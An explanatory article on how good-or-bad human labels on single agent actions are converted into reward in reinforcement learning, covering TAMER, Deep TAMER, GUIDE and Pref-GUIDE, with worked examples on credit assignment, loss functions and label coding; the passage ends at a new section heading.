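# Good-or-bad labels on single actions, and how they are turned into reward

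## What a good-or-bad label on an action is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numbers that score its behaviour. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces those numbers. When nobody can write a good rule, a person can instead watch the agent and mark single actions as good or bad. Each mark is called a critique, and the person is called the trainer. The agent still needs a number for every action, including the many that nobody marked, so somebody has to decide how to turn the marks into numbers.

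For example, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had nine people judge a program's moves in Tetris by pressing "p" for approval or "n" for disapproval. While each piece fell, the trainer judged where the program had put the previous one. The instructions warned trainers not to press a key until a move was complete. They could leave a move unlabeled, or press a key several times to make a label stronger. Practice took about ten minutes and the real session about fifteen. Nobody told the trainers how the program learned, and at least a quarter of them did not know how to program.

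### States, actions and returns

The trainer judges a state-action pair, (*s*, *a*). The state, *s*, is the situation the agent faces, and the action, *a*, is what the agent does there. In Tetris, the state is the board and the falling piece. Knox and Stone's Tetris program chose a final resting place for the piece from a list of legal ones, and they counted that choice as the action, rather than each move left or right, so that more than a second passed between actions and a person could keep up. In their other task, a simulated car chose an action roughly every 150 milliseconds, too fast for any trainer to label each one. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. The rule may be random, in which case π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of choosing *a* in *s*.

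The other terms concern numbers, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set most of them out in the standard way. Reward, *r*, is the number the agent receives for one step. Return, *G*, is the sum of rewards over time, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each later reward a little more:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ *r*₁ + γ² *r*₂ + …

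At γ = 0, only the reward from the present step counts. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 received two steps from now adds 0.25 to the return, and at γ = 1 it adds the full 1 however late it comes. Standard algorithms search for the policy with the highest expected return, so an action with a poor reward now may still be the right one if it leads to larger rewards later.

The action value, *Q*π(*s*, *a*), is the return to expect from taking *a* in *s* and following the policy π from then on. Averaging the action values over everything π might choose in that state gives the state value, *V*π(*s*). The advantage is the difference between them:

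*A*π(*s*, *a*) = *Q*π(*s*, *a*) − *V*π(*s*)

An action's advantage can fall without the action getting any worse. Suppose that each cleared line in Tetris earns a reward of 1, that γ is 1, and that the policy chooses each of two placements half the time. Placement X leads on average to 10 further cleared lines and placement Y to 6. The state is then worth 8, and the advantages are +2 for X and −2 for Y. If the agent then learns to choose X every time in this state, and nothing else changes, X still leads to 10 lines, but the state is now worth 10 as well, so the advantage of X drops to 0.

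A critique is one of two words, "good" or "bad", that a trainer attaches to a state-action pair. It is not obvious whether "good" is closest to a reward, an action value or an advantage.

### Critique and its neighbours

Kaufmann and colleagues sort the ways of teaching an agent by six attributes, four of which define critique. The person judges a single instance rather than comparing it with another. They observe the behaviour rather than produce it. Their judgement is explicit, meaning given on purpose, so a trainer's involuntary wince does not count. They aim to evaluate what happened, whereas in other kinds of feedback they instruct the agent or describe the task.

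The definition leaves the other two attributes open. A critique may address raw behaviour or some feature of it, and it may cover one action, a stretch of behaviour or a whole episode (one run of the task from start to finish). A label on a single action is the most fine-grained kind of critique. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, fine-grained feedback is much easier to learn from because it leaves less doubt about which action deserves credit or blame. But it is also tedious to give, and a person judging a single step has less context.

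Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe feedback along nine dimensions and reach nearly the same definition. They also distinguish feedback people volunteer from feedback they give when asked. The Tetris trainers volunteered theirs, which makes their silences hard to interpret. Metz and colleagues note that silence can be taken as agreement. Knox and Stone designed their program to learn nothing from an unmarked move, because the trainer might have looked away or stopped training.

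A critique, which labels a single action good or bad, is easy to confuse with a comparison because each is a single bit and the terms overlap. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), for example, uses "binary human feedback" to mean comparisons: an annotator looks at states or segments from two robot runs and records a 1 for preferring the first and a 0 otherwise. A comparison ranks two options but doesn't show whether either is good. Someone who prefers the first of two Tetris placements may think both are terrible. Labeling each placement separately would show this, but it wouldn't rank two placements that received the same label.

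In a demonstration, the person performs the task. In a correction, the person changes what the agent did, either afterwards or by taking over while the agent is still acting, which Kaufmann and colleagues call an intervention. Both show the agent something better to do, whereas a "bad" label only rules out the action it took. In Tetris, a position may allow a couple of dozen other placements, and the agent can't learn from the label which of them the trainer would have liked.

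Critique is harder to distinguish from a live numeric reward. A person could in principle act as the reward function by giving a number after every step. Kaufmann and colleagues think this is usually impractical because it is a lot of work, the program has to wait for each number, and people find it hard to keep their numbers consistent. A critique can come late or not at all, and it is used as data for inferring a reward. In practice, though, the two overlap. The Tetris trainers' repeated key presses added up to a number, and some of the earliest systems used the human signal directly as the reward in a standard learning algorithm.

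### Why people use it, and what it lacks

Critique is popular mainly because almost anyone can give it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, note that the user only has to click "+" or "-". Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, argued that a trainer need only watch, judge and send a signal, so a person who could never pilot a simulated helicopter can still tell whether it is flying well. A trainer may also know that a move was poor without knowing why, which makes critique much easier to give than advice. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in commercial chat systems, which Metz and colleagues mention, collect the same kind of feedback on a whole answer.

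The evidence for this accessibility is weaker than the argument for it. In the simulated-car task, the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the fifteen with one, or marginally better, but four people are too few to settle much. Knox and Stone assumed from intuition that judging a performance takes less mental effort than giving one, but did not measure it. An easy signal is also not necessarily the best one. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report experiments by Krening and Feigh that compared critique with action advice, in which the person names the action to take. Advice needed less training time, produced better performance and gave users a better experience.

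A more basic weakness is that "good" has no stated baseline. A trainer might be comparing the action with the best possible move, an average player's move, or the agent's own recent behavior. Kaufmann and colleagues write that feedback on one instance alone "lacks any grounding" and so makes it hard for the person to be consistent. In a comparison, the other option supplies the baseline. If trainers judge against the agent's present habits, their labels will behave like the advantage of placement X, which was positive while the agent chose X half the time and fell to zero once X became routine. The same placement could then be labeled "good" early in training and get no praise later. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, though they had not tested the idea.

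### A corridor with a goal

Much of what happens to a label after the key press does not depend on this ambiguity, and it is easiest to see in an example where the meaning of "good" is clear. An agent stands in a corridor, three steps from a goal. Its two actions are forward, which takes it one step nearer to the goal, and back, which takes it one step farther away. Neither ever fails, and the corridor continues behind the starting point, so back is always possible. The state is the number of steps left, from 3 at the start to 0 at the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent receives nothing more.

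A trainer labels forward good and back bad in every state, without mistakes. The discount factor is 0.9. The corridor itself gives no reward, so all of the agent's reward comes from the labels. A human onlooker would need only the labels to know that the task is to walk forward three times. Whether an agent that maximises return will do so depends on which numbers stand for good and bad.

### Origins

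Researchers borrowed the method from animal training, and one of the first programs to learn by it was Cobot, a chat agent in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, reports that between May and October 2000 the program took 63,123 actions of nine kinds, such as raising a topic or introducing two users to each other. In that time 254 users rewarded or punished it 3,171 times, or about once for every twenty actions. They could use explicit commands, but the program also counted a typed hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. The user who trained it most gave 594 of these responses, and for that user Cobot learned to choose their favourite word game with probability 0.99. Satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback, and the average reward fell over the five months even where the learning had worked. *Reinforcement Learning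 with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), studied people training a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The robot learned from the sum of the human signal and the environment's own reward, and people used their signal to steer its next actions as well as to judge its past ones. Cobot and the kitchen robot both treated the human signal as reward in a more or less ordinary learning algorithm. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone presented in 2008, instead fitted a model of the trainer's feedback and chose whichever action the model scored highest. Nine people trained it to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines a game. The closest competing method Knox and Stone found cleared 5 at that stage and took 120 games to reach 50. Other methods learned nothing in their first hundred games or more, but they ended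 far ahead, with peaks from about 3,000 lines a game to more than 500,000.

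## From a button press to a fitted reward function

Cobot and the kitchen robot used each human signal as reward when it came, so an action that drew no response earned no reward from the people watching. TAMER instead fits a function, Ĥ(*s*, *a*), that estimates the feedback the trainer would give for action *a* in state *s*. The function returns a number for every action, including those nobody has marked. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes this as reward replacement, because the agent maximises predicted human feedback instead of a reward from the task. In Tetris, for example, a TAMER agent does not learn from the game's score.

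### One turn of the loop

At every time step the program adds up the key presses since the last step into a single number, *h*. One press of approval might count as +1 and one of disapproval as −1. If *h* is not zero, the program compares it with the model's prediction for the action the trainer was judging, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The program then reads the new state, predicts *h* for every available action, takes the action with the highest prediction, and waits for the next step.

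Knox and Stone left the choice of model open. In both of their 2009 tasks they used a linear one, which describes a state-action pair by a list of numbers called features, *f*, and predicts the feedback as a weighted sum of them, *w* · *f*. The weights start at zero, and each label changes them by this rule:

error = *h* − *w* · *f*

*w* ← *w* + α × error × *f*

The step size α is a small positive number that sets how far one label can move the model.

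In Tetris, the features record how a placement changes the board. Knox and Stone used 22 of them, including the height of each column and the number of holes, meaning empty cells with a block somewhere above. Suppose the model uses only the holes feature, α is 0.1, and the trainer marks the first placement bad after it creates two holes. The model had predicted 0, so the error is −1, and the weight on holes moves from 0 to 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. The prediction for the same placement would now be −0.4. On a different board, the model predicts −0.2 for a placement that creates one hole and 0 for a placement that creates none, so the program will choose the second, even though the trainer has marked only the first placement on the earlier board.

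So an unmarked action gets its predicted reward from the features it shares with marked ones, and those features limit how accurate the prediction can be. If the trainer disliked the placement because it made the stack too tall, the weight on holes would still change. In the full model, the label adjusts the weight of every feature that changed, and later labels are needed to determine which ones mattered.

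An agent that always takes the action with the highest prediction never deliberately explores, which would be a serious fault in most reinforcement learning. Knox and Stone found that this lack of exploration did no harm in their tasks. Bad labels lower an action's prediction until another action overtakes it, so the trainer in effect decides when the agent tries something new. They concede that this fails when the trainer doesn't know about some actions or can't judge them.

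When *h* is zero, the program skips the update. Counting silence as a label of 0 would slowly undo good training. Suppose the model predicts 1 for an action described by a single feature equal to 1, and a satisfied trainer stops commenting on it. With α at 0.1, ten silent steps would lower the prediction to 0.35. Skipping the update avoids this, but if the trainer presses each key once within the same step, the two labels add up to zero and the program treats them as silence.

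By the time a Tetris trainer judges a placement, the program has already chosen where the next piece will go, so it can repeat a bad placement once before the first label has any effect.

TAMER doesn't add up predictions over future steps. Knox, Stone and Breazeal point out in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* that this is the same as reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0. They assume that the trainer has already looked ahead and marks a placement bad because of the trouble it will cause later. In the corridor, the predictions settle near +1 for forward and −1 for back, and the agent walks to the goal. Any other pair of numbers would work if forward had the higher one. The drawback is that the trainer has to teach the right action in each situation and can't just point to the outcome they want. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) write in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*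 that the trainer "must micromanage the agent's behavior".

### Which action a label belongs to

In Tetris, it is obvious which action each label refers to. This is less clear in Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car sits between two hills and must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. Each step lasts about 0.15 seconds, so the car takes several more actions before the trainer can press a key. Knox and Stone assume that each label refers to exactly one step. Since the program can't determine which one, it computes the probability that the label refers to each recent step. They call this probability the step's credit.

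The calculation needs a guess about how long trainers take to respond. Let *d*(*x*) be the probability density of a delay of *x* seconds. A step that began *b* seconds before the label and ended *e* seconds before it gets the credit

*c* = ∫ *d*(*x*) d*x*, taken from *e* to *b*,

and the credits of all the steps add up to 1. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone spread the delay evenly over 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The density is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 inside that interval and zero outside it, so a step's credit is 2.5 times the number of seconds it spent inside the interval. For a label that arrives just as a step ends:

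| Step | Seconds before the label | Seconds inside the interval | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The latest step gets nothing because Knox and Stone concluded from studies of human response times that nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds. If the label had come 0.05 seconds into a new step, the same arithmetic would give the five latest steps, from newest to oldest, 0, 0, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25.

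The program then adds up the features of the recent steps, each multiplied by its credit, and applies the linear rule to the sum as if it described a single action. Suppose each of the four steps in the table has its own feature, all the weights are zero, and α is 0.1. A label of +1 raises the four weights by 0, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.0375. The trainer meant only one of those steps, so at least two weights rose that should not have. Further labels correct this as long as the same actions appear again alongside different ones. Two actions that nearly always occur together are hard to tell apart, however many labels the trainer gives.

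In 2008 Knox and Stone suggested sharing out a label differently, by applying it to all earlier actions with a weight that shrinks exponentially with age. A later method called COACH does roughly this. The version of TAMER that Knox, Stone and Breazeal ran on a robot instead makes one training example for each state-action pair and adds up the shares of every label that fell near it.

That robot, called Nexi, could also cause timing errors itself. Knox trained it with a hand-held remote whose two buttons gave +1 and −1. It chose whether to turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still based on the position of a movable object. After choosing a new action, the robot took a moment to change its visible motion, so a label for what Knox saw could be assigned to a different action in the program's record. The team lengthened the steps to 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 seconds for the rest.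 Sessions failed most often because the tracking cameras lost the object and the robot kept acting on its last known position, which the team fixed with an audible alarm. Knox taught five behaviours with the same algorithm, one before the team added the alarm and four after. They included keeping a conversational distance from the object and turning away from it, and each took between 4.7 and 27.3 minutes of active training. Knox was the only trainer and had designed the method, so these results are little guide to how anyone else would do.

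Nexi's nonlinear model predicted the feedback for an action from the most similar situations in which the robot had taken that action. It averaged the labels from those situations, shrinking each one further towards zero the less similar its situation was to the current one. The prediction was therefore close to zero when the current situation was unlike any in which Knox had labelled that action, whereas the linear Tetris model can give extreme predictions for boards unlike any the trainer has seen. The model shrank the labels because one or two harsh ones early on could otherwise have stopped the robot from ever trying an action again.

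### Two ways to fit the same labels

The linear rule is a way of minimising squared error, the square of the gap between label and prediction. This matters once a trainer is inconsistent. Suppose somebody marks the same state-action pair good 7 times and bad 3 times, with good as +1 and bad as −1. The prediction *x* that minimises

7 (1 − *x*)² + 3 (−1 − *x*)²

is 0.4, the average of the ten labels.

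The other common approach treats the problem as classification. The model predicts a probability *p* that the trainer will say "good", and the fitting procedure minimises the cross-entropy,

−7 ln *p* − 3 ln(1 − *p*),

which penalises the model for giving a low probability to what the trainer actually said. The minimum is at *p* = 0.7. A designer can use that probability as the reward, or convert it to log-odds, ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, which are positive when "good" is the likelier label and negative when it isn't.

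The three numbers 0.4, 0.7 and 0.85 carry the same information. With *p* at 0.7, the average label is 2*p* − 1, or 0.4, and the log-odds are about 0.85 and rise whenever *p* does. If the model stores a separate number for each state-action pair, an agent that takes the action with the highest prediction will behave identically under all three. Knox and Stone note more generally that such an agent needs only a model that ranks the actions in each state as the trainer would. They welcomed this because, after a few minutes of small updates, the predictions are usually still far from the true size of the trainer's feedback.

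The size of the predictions starts to matter when the agent adds them up. Suppose there are two routes of two steps each, with no discounting. On the first, the trainer marks both actions good 70% of the time. On the second, the trainer marks one action good 95% of the time and the other 40%. With squared error, the first route totals 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and the second 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the agent takes the first. With log-odds, the totals are 1.69 and 2.54, so the agent takes the second. The size of the gaps between predictions also affects an agent that picks actions at random, favouring those with higher predictions.

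The difference is larger when the labels are nearly unanimous. A pair marked good 99 times in 100 gets 0.98 from squared error and 4.60 in log-odds. If the trainer has never marked the pair bad, squared error stops at 1, but the log-odds keep growing for as long as the fitting continues, unless the designer caps or penalises them. Unanimous labels are common when each action has only a few, such as three good marks out of three.

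The two methods can also rank actions differently when actions share features, because the model then can't fit every pair exactly. Suppose a linear model predicts 3 for a placement the trainer marked good. The squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4, the same as for a prediction of −1, which has the wrong sign. If the predictions are read as log-odds, the cross-entropy loss is only 0.05 for 3 and 1.31 for −1. Fitting by squared error may therefore worsen predictions for difficult actions in order to lower predictions that are too high for obviously good ones. This seems a fair reason to prefer cross-entropy for yes-or-no labels, though if a trainer presses a key three times for emphasis, squared error can use that number directly and a two-way classifier can't.

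Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a classifier with cross-entropy and used its probability directly as reward. The feedback was the electrical response that a person's brain produces on noticing an error, recorded by electrodes on the scalp. Nobody gave it on purpose, so it was not a critique in the sense defined earlier. The classifier estimated the probability that a stretch of signal contained this response, and the agent's reward was 1 minus that probability, together with signals from the task for success and collisions. The agent, a simulated robot arm, had to move a can past obstacles. Using brain recordings from 12 people, it consistently did better than an arm with only the sparse task reward, and often came close to one with a detailed hand-written reward, even though the classifier was barely better than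 chance for some of the 12. But Kim replayed the recordings from an existing dataset, so nobody's brain was responding to the arm during training. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a signal this noisy, but not whether a person watching the arm live would produce a usable signal.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

TAMER learned Tetris remarkably quickly, averaging 65.89 lines a game by the third game. When Knox and Stone ran Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns action values from the game's own score, it reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. A form of policy iteration and a genetic algorithm peaked far higher, but they needed 1,500 and 3,000 games respectively.

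TAMER's lead at game three is less clear-cut than it looks. Knox and Stone report the nine trainers' third run, after two practice runs. The nearest rival cleared 5 lines at that stage, but its designers had another version that cleared about 42. They rejected it because it had lost what it had learned by the fifth game and ended up playing worse than at random. TAMER cleared about one and a half times as many lines as that version at game three and, more importantly, kept what it had learned.

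Its agents also stopped improving very early. Most trainers stopped labelling by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. Knox and Stone suspected the linear model and the fixed step size, which keeps the weights from settling as new labels arrive. Other researchers had cleared hundreds of thousands of lines with a linear combination of much the same features, so the features are good enough for choosing placements. They may still be too crude for predicting the trainer's label for each placement, which is a harder task than TAMER strictly requires. A trainer who plays only moderately well may also be unable to tell a good placement from an excellent one, in which case the labels would not help the agent improve further.

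In Mountain Car, 19 people each trained an agent three times for 20 episodes, and Knox and Stone counted only the second and third runs. They compared the results with two versions of Sarsa, one tuned to do well over the first 3 episodes and one over 20. TAMER agents beat the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for about five episodes and then matched it. Over all 20 episodes, TAMER agents spent less total time getting to the goal than either version. Results depended a good deal on the trainer. Agents trained by the best five people outperformed both versions of Sarsa, while agents trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. This is the more careful of the two comparisons, because Knox and Stone tuned Sarsa themselves on the same task, and its result is much more modest.

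### Deep TAMER

Both tasks used hand-chosen features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) tested whether the method could work from raw images, using the Atari game Bowling. The state was the two most recent screens, or 51,200 numbers. A linear model over that many pixels is unlikely to learn what a trainer cares about in 15 minutes, so they replaced it with a neural network.

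Most of the network was trained without the trainer's labels. Before any person was involved, Warnell and colleagues recorded screens from random play and trained an encoder, a network that compresses the screens to 100 numbers, along with a second network to rebuild the screens from those numbers. They then froze the encoder and used the labels to train a small network on top of it, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the four actions. Those sizes imply that roughly 2,000 weights were learned from the labels, compared with 76,035 weights in the encoder.

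Even so, labels were scarce. A trainer gave about one every 25 steps, or around 1,000 in a 15-minute session. Warnell and colleagues therefore stored every label with the steps it might refer to. The program updated the network once whenever a new label came in, so that the trainer could see an immediate effect, and again every 10 steps using stored labels. It made about 10 updates from stored labels for every 4 from new ones. Reusing labels gets more learning out of each one, but it assumes that an old label still reflects what the trainer wants. In 2008 Knox and Stone had argued for giving recent labels more weight, because they expected trainers' standards to rise.

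Deep TAMER also handles credit differently. TAMER blends its predictions for the recent steps and compares the result with the label, while Deep TAMER compares the label with each step's prediction separately and multiplies each squared error by the step's credit. Suppose a label of +1 has equal credit on two steps, for which the model predicts 2 and 0. TAMER's blended prediction is 1, which matches the label, so nothing changes. Deep TAMER pulls both predictions towards 1. It does the same to the prediction for every action near a label, so it can learn which action earned the label only from seeing labels in varied situations. Many actions are affected, because Warnell and colleagues assumed a delay anywhere from 0.2 to 4 seconds. At 20 steps a second, each label applies to about 76 steps, each with a credit of about 0.013.

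Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Each first played two games of Bowling, practised training for 10 minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15. Five people trained agents with the original linear TAMER on the same screens, and those agents learned nothing useful. The Deep TAMER agents passed the trainers' average score after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. All nine did at least as well as their own trainers, and six did better. Evidently, a trainer can recognise good bowling without being able to bowl well, as Knox and Stone had argued about helicopters. However, the trainers had played only two games, so their scores were easy to beat.

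Warnell and colleagues also ran two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the game's score, and neither made meaningful progress in 15 minutes. Published algorithms of that kind reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 even after days of training. We can't tell from the experiment which of Deep TAMER's changes improved the results, because the linear agents lacked all three of the neural network, the encoder and the stored labels. Bowling also isn't always hard for ordinary reinforcement learning. In a later version of the game, where the agent makes one decision per roll instead of twenty a second, a standard algorithm did about as well as agents with human trainers.

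### Live feedback since 2024

That later version comes from *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study with 50 adults who had no knowledge of the algorithms. Instead of pressing good and bad keys, the trainers moved a mouse over a window to rate the agent at each moment, on a continuous scale from negative to positive. Since the signal never stops, Zhang and colleagues dropped the spreading of credit and shifted all the feedback back in time by a fixed delay, 2 seconds for Bowling and 1 second for two maze games. They chose these delays by testing the system on themselves.

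GUIDE also uses the feedback differently from TAMER. For the first 10 minutes, GUIDE adds the person's score directly to the game's own reward, and the agent maximises return with a discount factor of 0.99. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to predict the scores by minimising squared error. The person then leaves, and the network's predictions replace their scores for another 10 minutes. TAMER instead uses its fitted function to choose every action.

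In the maze games, one a search for treasure and the other a chase after a hiding opponent, GUIDE agents had success rates up to 30 percent higher than the same algorithm without a trainer, and reached its level in half the time. They beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 50 percent, but the Deep TAMER agents also had labels instead of a continuous score, got no reward from the game, and looked only one step ahead. The second comparison is therefore good evidence for GUIDE as a whole but weak evidence for any one part of it, including the use of continuous scores instead of labels. Zhang and colleagues tested the network that replaces the trainer only by looking at its predictions on new episodes, and those predictions seemed sensible to them.

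A mouse that reports a value at every moment leaves no gaps in the feedback, whereas TAMER allows gaps and ignores them. People may give different feedback when prompted than when they volunteer it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a virtual workshop, where participants sorted crates next to a moving robot and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether it kept enough distance. One group of 23 could open the feedback window whenever they liked. For the other 21, it opened after every third crate. The prompted group gave more labels, an average of 9.22 each against 5.24, and reported no more mental effort. But 93% of their labels were positive, against 78% in the other group, and the labels clearly tracked how safe people later said they had felt only in the group that chose when to give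 feedback.

Volunteered labels thus seem to carry more information each, probably because people speak up when something has bothered them. Coroiu and colleagues admit that the prompts may have had an unfair disadvantage, since they appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, and a safety stop meant that the distance was always in some sense sufficient. They also left out four people who never gave feedback, and they trained no robot on the labels, so it is still unknown whether 5 informative labels would teach it more than 9 less informative ones.

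Ji and Chen (2025), who had helped build GUIDE, questioned a different part of its design in *Pref-GUIDE*. Fitting a network by squared error assumes that a trainer scores by the same standard throughout. Ji and Chen went back to the scores of the 50 trainers and found nearly identical moments, at least 100 steps apart, with very different scores. They think that trainers reward any sort of exploration early on and later expect results, much as Knox and Stone had supposed. However, inattention would produce the same pattern, and the pictures Ji and Chen offer as evidence can't distinguish the two explanations.

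Their remedy is to trust a score only in comparison with others given at about the same time. They take ten consecutive scores, which cover 5 seconds, and compare every one with every other, making 45 pairs. In each pair the stretch of behaviour with the higher score counts as preferred, unless the two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, in which case the pair counts as a tie. They then fit a reward function *r* by cross-entropy, so that the probability of preferring A to B comes out as

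P(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

If A wins 7 of 10 comparisons against B, A's fitted reward is 0.85 higher than B's, the same log-odds as before. The formula depends only on this difference, so adding 5 to every reward would not change its result. Behaviour that the trainer scored above zero may therefore end up with a negative reward.

The same conversion would work on plain good-or-bad labels, but some information would be lost. If seven labels in a window of ten are good and three are bad, 21 of the 45 pairs have a winner and the other 24 are ties. If the trainer marks all ten actions good, every pair is a tie, and the reward function can learn only that the actions were about equally good.

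Ji and Chen tested the new reward functions on the second phase of training, after the person has left. They extended this phase to 15 minutes for Bowling and 50 for the maze games, recruited no new trainers, and continued from saved copies of the GUIDE agents. For the 15 trainers who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, comparisons beat GUIDE's squared-error model in all three games. Across all 50 trainers the results were mixed, and the new method did slightly worse in the treasure game. When Ji and Chen dropped the 5-second windows and compared scores from any two moments, performance fell. This drop supports their account better than the pictures do, since inattention alone would spoil nearby comparisons as much as distant ones.

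Ji and Chen got still better results by combining reward functions through a vote. They fitted a separate reward function to each of the 50 trainers, compared each pair of behaviours using all 50 functions, and used the share of votes as the label for training a final reward function. Agents trained on that final function beat both the GUIDE agents and the agents trained on one person's comparisons in every game. In the two maze games, they also beat agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts. However, the vote drew on fifty people's scores, whereas each GUIDE agent continued with a model of one person. Training a single model on everyone's scores, without a vote, did better than voting in Bowling but not in either maze game.

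## Which numbers stand for good and bad, and how far ahead the agent adds them up

A designer who turns good-or-bad labels into reward has to pick a number for each label. Good and bad could become 1 and 0, 1 and −1, or 0 and −1. An agent that looks only one step ahead will learn the same behaviour from all three pairs, but if the agent adds up future rewards, the choice can determine whether it ever finishes the task.

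### Pacing up and down the corridor

Take the corridor again, with the goal three steps away, forward marked good, back marked bad and a discount factor of 0.9. Let good be worth 1. Walking straight to the goal earns

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

and then nothing more, because the episode ends. Now let bad be worth 0. An agent that steps forward, then back, then forward again, and never stops, earns 1 on every other step:

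1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

An agent that maximises return will therefore never reach the goal, even though the trainer made no mistakes. If bad is worth −1 instead, the same pacing earns (1 − 0.9) / 0.19 = 0.53, and the agent walks to the goal.

Let *b* be the value of bad, the label for a backward step. Pacing from the start earns (1 + 0.9*b*) / 0.19, and walking to the goal earns 2.71, so walking to the goal is better only if *b* is below about −0.54.

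That isn't quite enough to make the agent finish, because it can also walk most of the way and pace in front of the goal. At *b* = −0.6, pacing at the start earns 2.42, but taking one step forward and then pacing between the last two cells earns 1 + 0.9 × 2.42 = 3.18, which is more than 2.71. The temptation is greatest one step from the goal. Finishing from there earns 1, while stepping back and returning forever earns

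*b* + γ + γ²*b* + γ³ + … = (*b* + γ) / (1 − γ²).

Finishing is better if *b* is below 1 − γ − γ². At a discount factor of 0.9, bad must cost more than 0.71.

| Discount factor | Bad must be worth less than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | −0.71 |
| 0.99 | −0.97 |

Coding the labels as 1 and 0 works in the corridor up to a discount factor of about 0.62. Coding them as 1 and −1 works for every discount factor in the table, but at 0.99 it leaves almost no margin for error. If the fitted reward for a backward step comes out at −0.95 instead of −1, the agent will pace back and forth forever. The same thing can happen if the trainer makes one kind of labeling mistake more often than the other.

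The two codings differ by a constant as well as in scale. To get from 1 and −1 to 1 and 0, halve both numbers and then add 0.5. Halving every reward does not change which policy is best, but adding 0.5 gives the agent extra reward for every step, whatever the step is. The discounted total of this extra reward is 1.36 over the three-step walk and 5 over an episode that never ends.

### Making the numbers negative

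With good at 0 and bad at −1, pacing from the start earns −4.74 and walking to the goal earns 0, so the agent no longer prefers to pace. But suppose it has a third action, waiting, which the trainer marks good because a pause seems harmless. Waiting forever also earns 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer the goal, and a small error in the fitted reward could determine what it does. If the fitted reward is −0.01 for forward and 0 for waiting, the agent never moves. FRESH, a later system that adds labels to a game's own reward, includes a penalty for staying in place.

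Coding the labels as 1 and −1 makes the problem with waiting even worse, because an agent that gets 1 for every pause collects a discounted total of 10 by standing still forever.

Making both numbers negative would fix this, but it would also make the agent hurry to any ending, including bad ones. With good at −1 and bad at −2, walking to the goal totals −2.71, waiting forever totals −10 and pacing totals −14.7, so the agent hurries to the goal. But if there is a pit one step behind the start, and falling in ends the episode, stepping back into it totals −2, which is better than walking to the goal.

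Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, considered all-negative labels but rejected them because the designer would have to know in advance that every ending is a success, and the trainer could no longer decide which endings are desirable. The designer could instead give success and failure larger numbers of their own, but this needs more than two labels.

### What a discount factor of 0 gives up

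With a discount factor of 0, as in TAMER, all that matters is which of the two numbers is larger, so all four codings produce the same walk to the goal once the agent has labels for every action. Before then, the values themselves can also matter, because many programs start all predictions at 0. If good is worth −1, an unlabeled action will look better than one the trainer has praised.

The drawback of a short-sighted agent is that the trainer has to do all the looking ahead. If the trainer doesn't foresee the trouble an action will cause, the agent has no other way to learn about it.

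A far-sighted agent can learn from far fewer labels. Suppose the corridor trainer stays silent until the agent reaches the goal, then marks that last step good. If a good label is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, an agent that knows the corridor's layout values the final step at 1, the one before it at 0.9 and the first at 0.81, so it walks to the goal. An agent with a discount factor of 0 learns only what to do in the last cell.

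Most researchers who used human reward chose low discount factors without remarking on it. Values below 0.9 are rare when a programmer writes the reward function, but Knox and Stone asked some of these researchers for unpublished values and found 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for the kitchen robot and between 0.75 and 0.9 for three other projects. Another project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value.

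### Trainers mostly say "good"

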